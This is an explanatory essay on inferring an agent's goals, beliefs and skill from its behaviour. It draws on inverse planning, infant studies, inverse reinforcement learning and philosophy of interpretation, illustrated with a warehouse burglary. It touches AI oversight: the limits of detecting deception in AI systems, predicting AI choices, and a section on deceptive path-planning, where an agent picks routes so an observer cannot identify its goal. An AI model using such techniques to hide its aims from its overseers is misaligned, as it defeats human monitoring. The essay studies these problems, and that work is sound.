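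### Compulsory steps and avoidable detours

The intruder's first 3 units along the aisle add no extra distance whether he wants the electronics or the documents, so those steps, like his choice of door, don't change the odds between the two goals. The same is true of any step that all the candidate goals require.

A detour is informative because it is unlikely under most goals. If the intruder goes out of his way to pass the loading bay when a shorter route was open, the extra distance would be a mistake under any goal that doesn't involve the loading bay. This inference requires that he could have avoided the detour. If a fallen rack had blocked the shorter route, walking past the loading bay would add no avoidable distance, whatever his goal.

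In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, a circle starts on the left, and a wall rises from the bottom edge in front of it. Goal A is in the top right corner and goal B in the bottom right. When the wall was solid, the circle had to go over the top to reach either goal, and people who watched it start to do so thought A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap in the middle, people who saw the same movement thought B much less likely, because a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap.

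### Asking a planner

Computer scientists have studied the same problem as plan recognition, or goal recognition. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional approach as matching what an agent does against a library of known plans. This works only if the library contains the right plan. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Héctor Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds a series of actions leading from a starting point to a goal.

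In the 2010 version, the observer runs the planner twice for each goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The probability of the observation is then:

P(observation | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (cost with − cost without)))

We observe that the intruder reached the 5-unit mark. A man who wants the electronics can walk 3 units and stop, or walk 7 units if he goes to the mark first. With β at 1, the probability that he reaches the mark is 1 / (1 + exp(4)), or about 0.018. A man who wants the documents can't avoid the mark, so his probability is 1, and the ratio is about 56 to 1, almost the same as before. If a second aisle of the same length also led to the documents, he could avoid the mark without walking farther, so his probability would be 0.5 and the ratio about 28 to 1.

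Rosa and colleagues applied this method to planning in 2026. Their planner treated its own unfinished plans as if they were a stranger's actions, and continued with those that most suggested the stranger was heading for the goal. This can be measured by P(actions | goal) or P(goal | actions), and the difference matters for any observer. Suppose the planner knows ten complete routes through a building, all equally likely, and two of them lead to the goal. All ten begin by crossing the lobby. Someone heading for the goal is certain to cross the lobby, so P(actions | goal) is 1, but P(goal | actions) is only 0.2. If the next step belongs to one of the two successful routes and to none of the others, P(actions | goal) falls to 0.5, while P(goal | actions) rises to 1.

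A plan can become less probable given its goal while becoming better evidence for that goal. Rosa and colleagues prove that adding a step never raises P(actions | goal). They also found that two practical approximations to their scores improved some of the best existing planners on standard benchmarks. This suggests that a path that looks purposeful is often a good one to follow. It doesn't test whether observers identify goals correctly, because the planner's goal was known from the start.

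### What infants expect

People seem to make the rationality assumption before they can talk. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues reported a habituation study in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). In this method, infants watch the same event repeatedly until they lose interest. The experimenters then change something and measure how long the infants look, on the theory that infants look longer at what they didn't expect.

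The infants watched a small circle leap over a barrier to reach a large one. The experimenters then took the barrier away. Sometimes the small circle still leapt, and sometimes it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the leap, even though they had already seen the circle move that way. Another group had first seen the circle leap when the barrier wasn't in its way, and they didn't look longer at the leap afterwards. So the first group had apparently taken the barrier as the reason for the leap, and expected a straight path once the barrier was gone.

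*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) cites later evidence that nine-month-olds interpret the behaviour of an abstract animated figure in a similar way. Baker and colleagues describe a wider set of studies in which infants who knew any two of the goal, the action and the surroundings could work out the third.

The 1998 paper is cautious about how much this shows about infants' understanding of minds. It gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side". The first mentions only an end and a means, and an infant could use that kind of answer to predict the straight path without any idea that circles or chickens want things. Such predictions work as long as the agent sees the situation correctly, but they would fail for an intruder who had misread the servicing schedule.

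Effort can also show how much a goal is worth. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, start from the idea that agents maximise utility, U, where

U = R − C

and R is the reward of reaching the goal and C the cost of the action. Suppose an agent will jump a medium barrier to reach a triangle but refuses a high one, and will jump a low barrier to reach a square but refuses a medium one. If staying put has a utility of 0, the triangle must be worth more than a medium jump and less than a high one, while the square must be worth more than a low jump and less than a medium one. The agent therefore values the triangle more, although it accepted one jump and refused one jump for each.

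Liu and colleagues showed such scenes to 24 ten-month-olds. They then put the agent on level ground, midway between the two targets, and had it approach one. The infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when it approached the target for which it had made the smaller jump, and 21.8 seconds when it approached the other.

A higher barrier also meant a longer and faster jump, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. In the next experiment, with another 24 infants, the agent climbed ramps of different steepness, and the averages were 30.9 and 27.1 seconds. But infants might still have been associating going higher with liking something more. In the last experiment, with 32 infants, the agent jumped across gaps of different widths, always to the same height, and the averages were 23.1 and 17.5 seconds.

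Each of these differences is modest, and individual infants varied a great deal. But all three differences go the same way, and the researchers had fixed the sample sizes and analyses in advance. No single feature of the movement explains all three results, so each experiment makes the others more convincing. The experiments do not show whether infants would also consider risk or the mental effort of planning, which often matter more to a burglar than the height of a jump.

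### Adults and mazes

Baker and colleagues tested whether adults' judgements match the predictions of inverse planning. In their first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a circle moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewer rated how likely each goal was. A cover story described the circles as intelligent aliens, so viewers knew they were watching agents but not how such agents usually behave.

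The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. In the first, the alien had a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change on the way. In the third, it could have a stop to make before its final goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb that involved no planning and picked whatever the alien had just moved towards as its goal.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

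| Model of the alien | Judging partway | Judging in retrospect | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment, so the correlation of 0.97 isn't much evidence for inverse planning by itself. The few cases where the two disagree are better evidence. When the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest move fit A and B equally well, people thought A nearly twice as likely as B. They were still taking the earlier detour into account, which is not part of the rule of thumb.

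The model with one fixed goal could account for a detour only as a mistake. It fitted people's ratings best with a β of 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted them best with a β of 2. An observer who considers too few goals will therefore tend to conclude that the agent is careless.

Allowing more complicated goals creates the opposite danger because, as Baker and colleagues point out, an observer can fit any path perfectly by assuming enough stops along it. The same worry arises with Duff's gunman, who took the long shot because he also wanted to get away. Bayes' rule limits this overfitting because the prior probability of making a stop has to be divided among all the places where the stop could be.

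Suppose half of all agents make a stop, at one of 100 equally likely places. The prior odds against any particular stop, compared with no stop, are 100 to 1. With β at 1, a detour through that place that adds 3 units to the route multiplies the odds by exp(3), or about 20, which leaves them at about 5 to 1 against. If the agent starts from somewhere else the next day and again goes 3 units out of its way to pass the same place, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour. This is why someone who always passes the same shop, whether coming home from the office or the doctor, probably has business there.

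People in the third experiment followed this pattern. They expected the alien to make a stop when its journeys had all bent towards a common point, and were more confident when the bend was larger or they had seen more journeys. They didn't expect one when a wall explained the bend, or when the paths wandered without meeting.

The samples were small and came from one university, and people are probably best at inferring goals in simple mazes. The correlations show that people draw roughly the same conclusions as a model that assumes a fairly rational agent, but they don't show that those conclusions are true of real agents.

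### Agents that plan badly

The formula uses β to model mistakes as slips in carrying out a good plan, but many mistakes are in the plan itself. Imagine a maze in which each key opens one door and then is gone. An agent wants a blue gem behind two doors. It has one key, uses it on the nearer door, and has none left for the other. No route now leads to the gem, so the remaining cost is infinite, and exp(−β × excess cost) is 0 for any positive β. The formula therefore rules out the blue gem as the agent's goal, even though it is obvious to anyone watching that the agent wanted it.

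Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, deal with such cases by giving the agent in their model limited foresight. It searches ahead, settles on a partial plan that looks promising, carries it out, and plans again from wherever it is. The length of each search varies at random, and very long searches are rare. An agent like this may easily use its key too early, so the observer can infer the goal from the failure.

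The same model is better at inferring goals from backtracking than a more conventional method, which assumes good planning and adds noise to each action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two on mazes. In one maze, an agent picks up one key, walks some way, then goes back for another. Only the blue gem requires the second key, so going back is strong evidence that the agent wants the blue gem. The conventional method kept giving a high probability to a yellow gem after the agent had turned back, because this kind of noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo what it has just done.

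In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. The new method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for the conventional method. The difference is large, but the sample was very small and the researchers had designed the paths to show inefficiency and failure.

They also tested whether their method found the right goal. Five people produced 30 paths each in two settings, and the method had to identify the person's goal three-quarters of the way through. It was right 79% of the time when there were three gems to choose from (guessing would give 33%), and 73% of the time when the person was stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words (guessing would give 20%). In a third setting, with simulated attackers and 20 possible sets of attacks on computer servers,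 it was right 87% of the time by the halfway point. A version of the conventional method reached 100% there, but only because it was given in advance the situations the attacker would pass through, which no real observer would know.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer an agent's goals together with its planning effort, which they model as a hidden variable for how long the agent thinks before acting. They applied the model to people's routes and to what speakers meant by their words, among other tasks. Inferring planning effort seems more realistic than assuming a single level of noise, because the same person can make no mistakes on an easy route and many on a hard one. However, the observer has to infer more unknowns from the same actions.

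Some inefficient movement has nothing to do with planning. People limp, dawdle and sway when they are tired. In *Beyond rationality* (2020), Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger proposed that observers compare an agent's movements with how that agent usually moves, not with the best possible path. In one experiment, people quickly learned an agent's quirks and discounted them when working out its goal. In another, people's tendency to give a reason for an unnecessary movement depended on how inefficient the movement was for that agent, not on how inefficient it was in itself.

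The excess cost in the formula should leave out what the agent wastes on every journey. If the intruder swerves towards the electronics, but the camera shows him swerving every ten paces from the door, the swerve is little evidence that he wants the electronics. A detective who has only a few seconds of film showing that one swerve can't make this correction, because he has nothing to compare it with.

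### When the movement is the goal

Some deliberate actions are an inefficient way to achieve anything. For example, a dancer may slide left, then slide right and end up where she began. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, argue that observers explain such actions by concluding that the movements themselves are the goal.

In their first experiment, 128 adults watched an animated character called Tim jump, move to one side, come back, jump, and move to the other side. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. All 26 described his intention as sorting. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space, and 49% said he intended the movements themselves, with answers such as "To jump and roll around".

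These answers also shaped what people expected next. Of those who thought Tim simply meant to make the movements, 84% expected the left-right pattern to continue, compared with 58% of those who saw the same empty scene but thought he was after something else. For a group of that size, 58% is not reliably above chance.

Schachner and Carey ran a second experiment to check whether people just describe what they saw when they have no better answer. This time they also asked what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody said the movements were his secret, and most people said that they didn't know or that there wasn't one. When Tim moved by himself, 14 of 30 people took the movements as the goal, but none of 30 did when he was asleep and a machine was pushing him along the same path.

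A third experiment separated inefficiency from other possible causes. When Tim hopped towards a box with a star in his hand, none of 30 people thought hopping was his goal. When he hopped towards the box and then away again, 10 of 30 did. Adding a third set of hops, back towards the box, raised the number to 12, and a fourth raised it to 13. Most of the change therefore came as soon as his path stopped being a sensible way to reach the box. If people had been responding to the amount of hopping, the numbers should have kept climbing steadily. If they had been responding to Tim's ending up where he started, the numbers should have dropped after the third set, which left him nearer the box.

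Inverse planning can account for this. The goal of making exactly these movements fits them perfectly, but every possible series of movements has such a goal, so each of these goals has a tiny prior probability. A goal such as sorting balls is therefore a better explanation whenever it fits reasonably well, and making the movements is the best explanation only when no other goal fits that well. The stranger with his spiral of pebbles is a similar case, since he seems to have wanted the spiral itself and not something else it would get him.

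Even so, about a third of the people who saw Tim in the empty space inferred that he had an outside goal. Some thought he was jumping to see over something, or to reach an object above him, though the animation showed neither. They kept assuming that he was acting efficiently, and imagined a scene in which he would be.

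## Why one plan fits many goals

Inverse planning ranks the goals an observer has listed, but several often tie. The intruder who took the documents may have wanted to sell them to a rival firm, keep them out of a court case or earn a fee for delivering them. He could have taken the same route to the same shelf for any of these reasons. When several combinations of goals, beliefs and abilities explain the same actions equally well, this is called underdetermination. A sharper film of his walk wouldn't help, because he would have walked the same way with any of these goals.

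### Steps that serve many goals

Much of what people do to reach one goal would serve other goals just as well. Someone who saves money may plan to buy a house or pay for a divorce, and someone who copies a master key could be after anything in the building. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. If so, an observer who sees an agent acquiring resources learns little about its final goal.

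Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tried to measure how much harder it is to identify the outlook behind an aim than the aim itself. They had a small language model play 36 characters in a grid world, combining four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration and speed) with nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They trained other programs to identify each character from its actions. The programs got the motivation right 98–100% of the time, but the best of them got the moral outlook right only 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The same action can fit several outlooks. Helping another character, for example, might come from altruism, the hope of a favour in return or a plan to build an alliance.

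Some of that gap may be due to the model playing its characters poorly. In one episode, a "chaotic evil" character reported a prison warden's abuses to the authorities, which Starace and Soule think probably reflects the model's safety training. If the characters behaved alike, no observer could have told them apart. The percentages also come from one model in one environment, and the programs did worse on behaviour from other models.

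### By-products that look like aims

Suppose the guard loses his job over the theft, and the detective learns that he and the intruder were old enemies. The theft now looks like a clever way to get the guard sacked. The intruder may well have foreseen that result, but he would have done the same things if he had wanted only the documents. Criminal courts have their own rules about foreseen results, but the detective can't use them to work out which result the intruder wanted.

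*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a simple version of the problem. An agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and its path sometimes runs through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y, though less than x, and so go through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations predict the same movements.

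Moving the maze's walls can help tell the possible goals apart. In one rearranged maze, the agent's behaviour shows that it values y. In another, it goes to y when y is no more than 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which gives some idea of how much it values y compared with x. The detective can't rearrange the warehouse, but he can ask whether the intruder passed up earlier chances to steal the documents on nights when someone else was on guard.

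### Trading desires against beliefs

Suppose the electronics are worth £2,000 to the intruder, but he takes the crate instead because it may contain a contract. If the contract is worth £30,000 to him and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that it's there, the crate is worth £3,000 to him on average. If the contract is worth only £4,000 to him but he thinks the chance is 3 in 4, the crate is also worth £3,000. He would therefore choose the crate whether he wanted the contract badly but doubted it was there, or wanted it less but thought it was probably there.

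Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting*, imagine an AI that manages a building and sees someone walk towards a closed door without first fetching the key. The AI can infer that he wrongly believes the door is open. However, if he is going to read the noticeboard beside the door, he may not have any false belief. Persiani and Hellström use the term "equivalence class" for all the models of an agent that make its actions rational. An observer can't tell from the actions alone which model is right.

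We usually already know something about an agent's goals or its beliefs. For example, we know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both an AI system's goals and its beliefs, so any attribution of intentions to it is very underdetermined.

Philosophers call the general version of this problem *radical interpretation*. Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language. To know what a sentence means, the interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes when he says it, but the speaker's sentences are the main evidence of what he believes. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter has to work out meaning and belief together. He proposed a principle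 of charity, under which the interpreter looks for a reading that makes the speaker mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) extends the problem to everything a person believes, wants and means. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his body would move in any circumstances, and asks how those facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires. One of the principles he proposes, the *Rationalization Principle*, is that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of Karl's actions should have the highest expected utility of his options, meaning the highest average value, weighting each outcome by how likely he thinks it is. This principle can't distinguish the desperate intruder from the mildly interested one, since the crate was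 the better choice for both.

Lewis's version of charity gives Karl the beliefs we would have reached with his evidence, including the mistakes we would have made, whereas a cruder version would give him our own beliefs and desires wherever possible. If the intruder had seen a packing list that put the contract in that crate, we should suppose that he was fairly confident of finding it there, even if the list was out of date, so we need not suppose that he was desperate for it. Lewis treats desires similarly. He assumes that Karl's basic values are roughly like ours but allows for differences in upbringing, such as having learned to like raw eel.

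In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that three charitable people with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same person in three different ways. Decision theory has theorems that derive an agent's degrees of belief and desire from its preferences, provided that the preferences meet certain conditions. These theorems seem to offer a firmer method than charity, but they argue that an interpreter who relies on the existing ones will still be left with several interpretations, be unable to interpret ordinary people, or need information that the physical facts don't provide.

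The detective is in a better position than this suggests. Lewis is asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes something, not how we could find out what he believes. Some philosophers think the physical facts don't fully settle what a person believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains their view that no single interpretation of a person is uniquely correct. They may be right about some fine distinctions between beliefs, but there is surely a fact about whether somebody paid the intruder to take the crate. The detective also knows a lot about other burglars. In his postscripts to the paper, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", and that he would have been right to ask about Karl alone only if Karl were unique.

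### When every reward fits

Computer scientists study how to infer goals from behaviour under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward function represents what an agent wants by giving each state of the world a number, and a policy specifies the agent's action in each state. The task is to recover the reward function from the policy.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the rewards for which a given policy is the best possible. The policy π is optimal for the reward R exactly when, for every action *a*,

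**(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0**

P_π holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and P_a holds the same probabilities for an agent that takes action *a*. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The condition therefore means that no single change of action would increase this expected reward.

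If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero for every policy, so the condition always holds. Someone who cares about nothing can't do better by acting differently. Amin and Singh point out that, for the same reason, further experiments can never rule out a reward of zero.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a goal can allow an action without making it likely. A man who cares about nothing might go anywhere, so he would be unlikely to go for the documents every time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that take better actions more often but keep some randomness in their choices. With a reward of zero, such an agent would choose completely at random, which an observer could easily recognise. The paper shows that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent act in sufficiently different environments,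 or with two different values of γ.

Amin and Singh also set aside differences that are only in the scale used to measure an agent's values. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They then show how an experimenter with complete control could find everything else about those values. She first offers choices between pairs of states until she knows which states the agent likes most and least. She then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches its choice. If the intruder is indifferent between getting the electronics for certain and taking a 30% chance of the documents and a 70% chance of nothing, the electronics are worth 0.3 on a scale where nothing is 0 and the documents are 1.

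Few observers have that much control. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10, even the most accurate estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

### Irrational planners

The experimenter's method works only if the agent always makes the best choice for itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases and blunders. Even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, any reward fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

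Suppose the intruder really wants the documents and is fairly good at getting what he wants. His behaviour also fits these four pairings:

- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** He cares about nothing, and would do exactly the same things whatever he cared about.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for each thing he does.** In every situation, the action he takes is worth 1 to him and every other action is worth 0. He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
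- **An anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward.** The action he takes is worth −1 and every other action is worth 0, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- **The true planner and the true reward, both reversed.** He hates having the documents, and he is as good at getting what he hates as the real man is at getting what he wants.

Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not single out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any such program needs only a few more lines to produce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The first three pairings above are nearly as simple as the behaviour, because each can be constructed from it in a few lines. The fourth is about as simple as the true pair, since it adds little more than two minus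 signs.

An observer who prefers the shortest account may prefer an absurd one, because a realistic account is probably longer. It has to specify how irrational the person is and about what. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument is limited because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic accounts are longer and give supporting examples, but they do not prove it.

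In practice, nobody knows what an intruder would do in every situation. The greedy account only lists what he does, so it can't predict what he will do in a building he has never entered. The account that he wants documents can, so watching him there could provide evidence for it. But the reversed account makes the same predictions as the true one everywhere, so watching him can't show which of the two is right.

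We reject the reversed account because we assume that people are better at getting what they want than at getting what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, and they argue that observers must share some such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Adams and Dickinson relied on one too when they assumed that rats who became ill after eating food pellets found the pellets less attractive. The lever presses alone don't rule out the reversed account, in which illness made the rats love the pellets and they stopped pressing the lever because they always work against their own desires.

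### Predicting the next choice

The detective might give up on motives and ask only what the intruder will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an AI system's past behaviour determines its choices in a new setting. They start from generous assumptions:

- The system has an internal model of what causes what, and chooses the action that this model says is best on average.
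- In the original setting, the model is right about the effects of every action.
- The observer can see the system's choices, their results and how well they serve its goal.

The observer therefore knows the goal and that the agent is rational. The only thing the observer doesn't know is what the agent believes about situations that haven't come up.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Among them, A cures everyone and B cures half. Which treatment will the system then choose for patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure?

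For the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway, A's cure rate is 50 percentage points higher than B's, which adds 20 points to A's overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to A or B when a drug has improved their blood pressure. The system might believe that A would cure all of them and B none, or the reverse, so this group could add or subtract up to 60 points. The system could therefore put A's advantage anywhere from −40 to +80 points, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

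Now suppose that 80% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, with the same cure rates. A's advantage would be at least 40 − 20 = 20 points, and the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose B. When the observer knows nothing else about the patient, the condition for ruling out B is:

**P(good pressure and A cures) − P(good pressure and B cures) − P(pressure not good) > 0**

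where each probability comes from the original setting. If neither treatment meets this condition against the other, there are always two internal models that fit everything the observer has seen and favour different treatments.

Bellot and colleagues show that seeing the system in more settings narrows the range. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice. The same is true if the system is pursuing some other goal and the observer doesn't know how it relates to the one he has been measuring. The researchers can still set limits when the observer knows the two goals usually go together.

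### Goals chosen after the fact

So far, the observer has started with a list of goals. But often he sees the actions first and then looks for a goal that explains them, which makes a good fit much weaker evidence of intent.

Suppose an observer has 50 candidate goals, and each has an independent 2% chance of fitting a set of unrelated actions. The chance that none fits is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one fits is about 64%. If the observer names one goal in advance, and the actions of an agent with that goal would be certain to fit it, then a fit has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.02, or 50. If he searches all 50 goals and reports only that one of them fits, the ratio is at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6.

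The best remedy is to name the goals beforehand. That is impossible when the events are over, but the detective can still base his theory on some of the evidence and test it on the rest. If the camera footage suggests that the intruder wanted the contract, the detective can write down what he would expect to find in the man's phone records before he looks at them. He should also count every goal he considered, including those he dropped.

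Counting the actions that don't fit is just as important. Suppose an agent with the proposed goal would act in a way that fits it 90% of the time, any other agent would do so 50% of the time, and the actions are independent. If a report mentions only the six actions that fit, the evidence appears to favour the goal by (0.9 / 0.5)⁶, or about 34 to 1. If there were also four actions that didn't fit, multiplying by (0.1 / 0.5)⁴ makes the evidence about 18 to 1 against the goal.

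### What narrows the field

The most useful evidence comes from points where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. The intruder's decision to walk past the electronics is one, though it is weaker evidence if they were locked to the shelves or he thought they contained trackers. It also doesn't show why he wanted the documents, since he could have walked past the electronics whether he had a buyer for the documents or wanted to help a friend in a court case.

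The effort and risk an agent accepts show how much he wants something, as in the experiments with infants and barriers. If the intruder had already tried twice to reach the same crate and had nearly been caught once, he probably didn't take it on a whim.

The easier methods an agent rejects are often even more informative. If the intruder wanted only the information in the documents, he could have photographed them and left no trace. If he knew this and took the crate anyway, he probably wanted the originals, or wanted the firm not to have them. But if he had no camera or was in a hurry, he didn't really have an easier method to reject.

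It also helps to see what the agent does when he reaches the supposed goal or finds that he can't. Someone who has what he came for usually stops, so if the intruder puts the crate in his van and goes back in, the crate probably wasn't all he wanted. The table shows how such behavior might distinguish four possible goals.

| What he wants | If he could photograph the documents | If the crate has gone | Once he has the crate |
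|---|---|---|---|
| To sell the information | Photographs them and leaves | Looks for copies | Contacts a buyer |
| To keep them out of court | Takes them anyway | Tries to find out who has them | Destroys them |
| To earn a delivery fee | Takes them as instructed | Calls whoever hired him | Hands it over |
| To hurt the firm | Takes or ruins them | Ruins something else | May do more damage |

These are only tendencies, and a careful courier might behave like a careful seller for some time. But if the intruder finds the crate gone and smashes the office computers, it becomes much less likely that he came for the delivery fee, even though his route fit all four goals equally well.

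If we already know what an agent wants, the same approach can reveal what it believes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments to cure a patient, where a hidden condition decides which one works. The experimenter varies the probability of the condition and notes when the agent switches. Suppose the first treatment works only if the condition is present, and the second only if it is absent. If the agent switches when the probability is 0.4, it must think that 0.4 times the first treatment's cure rate with the condition equals 0.6 times the second's cure rate without it. It therefore believes the first rate is 1.5 times the second.

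### Plans made for an audience

Inferring intent from a plan becomes harder if the agent knows that someone is watching. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. *Signals* are statements or actions whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, and a liar can send them as easily as an honest person. *Indices* are statements or actions that observers treat as evidence in themselves, believing them to be tied to the actor's capabilities or intentions. A note in the warehouse that reads "We only wanted the laptops" is a signal, while bolt cutters of the right size for the lock on the document cage are an index.

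Jervis warned that people can manipulate indices too, once they know which ones an observer relies on. If the intruder came to plant a microphone and knows that detectives look at what a thief leaves behind, he might take the documents and ignore the electronics to make the break-in look like industrial espionage. People are less likely to fake an action when doing so requires a large sacrifice, but an intruder who never wanted the electronics gives up little by leaving them.

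In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina studied an agent that chooses its path to keep an observer from identifying its destination for as long as possible. The observer uses a version of inverse planning, and the agent can mislead it by "hiding the real" goal or "showing the false" one.

For example, an intruder might enter an open warehouse where the electronics and the documents are each 10 units from the door and 12 units from each other. He wants the documents and could walk straight to them. To hide his goal, he can instead walk 8 units to the point midway between the two, then turn and walk the last 6 to the documents. He is equally far from both for the first 8 units, so the film gives no reason to favour either. To show a false goal, he can walk to the electronics first and then cross to the documents. This takes 22 units, and an observer who scores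 each goal by the extra distance walked will favour the electronics for the first 16.

Masters and Sardina use the term *last deceptive point* for the last place on a path where the observer is still mistaken or unsure about the destination. After that point, the path reveals the destination. An observer who suspects that the agent knew about the camera should therefore give more weight to the end of a route than to its beginning.

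The intruder's deceptive route through the midpoint is 14 units long, while the direct route is 10. A man who thought he was alone would have no obvious reason to walk the extra 4, so if nothing was blocking the direct route, the detour is some evidence that he knew about the camera.

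## What a plan shows about knowledge and skill

When an agent takes a step that would have been pointless if some fact were false, as with the intruder's detour, observers often conclude that the agent knew the fact.

### Facts a plan depends on

Suppose the document cage has bolts of an unusual size, and the police find a single spanner of that size in the intruder's pocket. If there are 20 sizes to choose from, an uninformed burglar who picks one at random has a 1 in 20 chance of bringing the right one. A burglar who knew the size would nearly always bring the right one, so the police are almost 20 times as likely to find that spanner on a burglar who knew the size as on one who didn't.

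A plan that would have worked whatever the facts were can fit its goal very well and still be no evidence of what the agent knew. An adjustable spanner would have opened the cage just as easily, and might even have been the better tool to bring, but the police would have learned nothing from it because it fits every bolt. The choice of door gave a ratio of 216 to 1 only because nearly every other combination of door and night would have set off an alarm.

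The agent may also have found out on the spot. If each alarm has a light that shows when it is on, an intruder can walk round the building and find the door whose alarm is off without seeing a schedule. Film of him stopping at four other doors would suggest he did this. His preparations are better evidence that he knew something in advance. If he bought the spanner on Monday, he had probably learned the size by then, and the detective can ask who could have told him.

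Even then, "knew" may be too strong. The intruder might have relied on a friend's hazy memory that happened to be right. His plan is evidence that he was counting on the fact, but not that he had good grounds for believing it.

### Preparing for trouble

Foresight shows in a different way, through preparation for things that might go wrong. Suppose the intruder had left a second van by the back gate and never needed it. Hiring it cost him £100, and getting trapped in the yard would have been as bad as losing £5,000. The van was worth hiring only if he thought the chance of a blocked front gate was at least 100 / 5,000, or 1 in 50. If he dreaded prison so much that getting trapped would have been as bad as losing £50,000, a chance of 1 in 500 would have been enough. So the van shows that he considered the danger, but the detective can't tell how likely he thought it was without knowing how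 much he feared it.

The second van is useful evidence partly because nothing happened to draw attention to it. An observer who starts from the obstacles that came up will notice the preparations that met them and miss the others. A man with string, tape and a torch in his pockets is prepared for some obstacle in almost any situation. The detective should also look for obstacles the intruder hadn't prepared for. If the crate weighed 40 kilos and he brought no trolley, he probably hadn't seen the crate before.

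### What success and failure show

Someone who opens a difficult safe has shown that he could open it at least once, with the tools and help he had. His success sets a lower bound on his ability. The height of that bound depends on how often a less able person would also have succeeded.

A longer run of successes is stronger evidence of skill. Someone with a low success rate could succeed at all of *n* independent attempts by luck, but any rate below 0.05^(1/*n*) would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. By that standard, one success rules out only rates below 5%, five rule out rates below 55%, and ten rule out rates below 74%.

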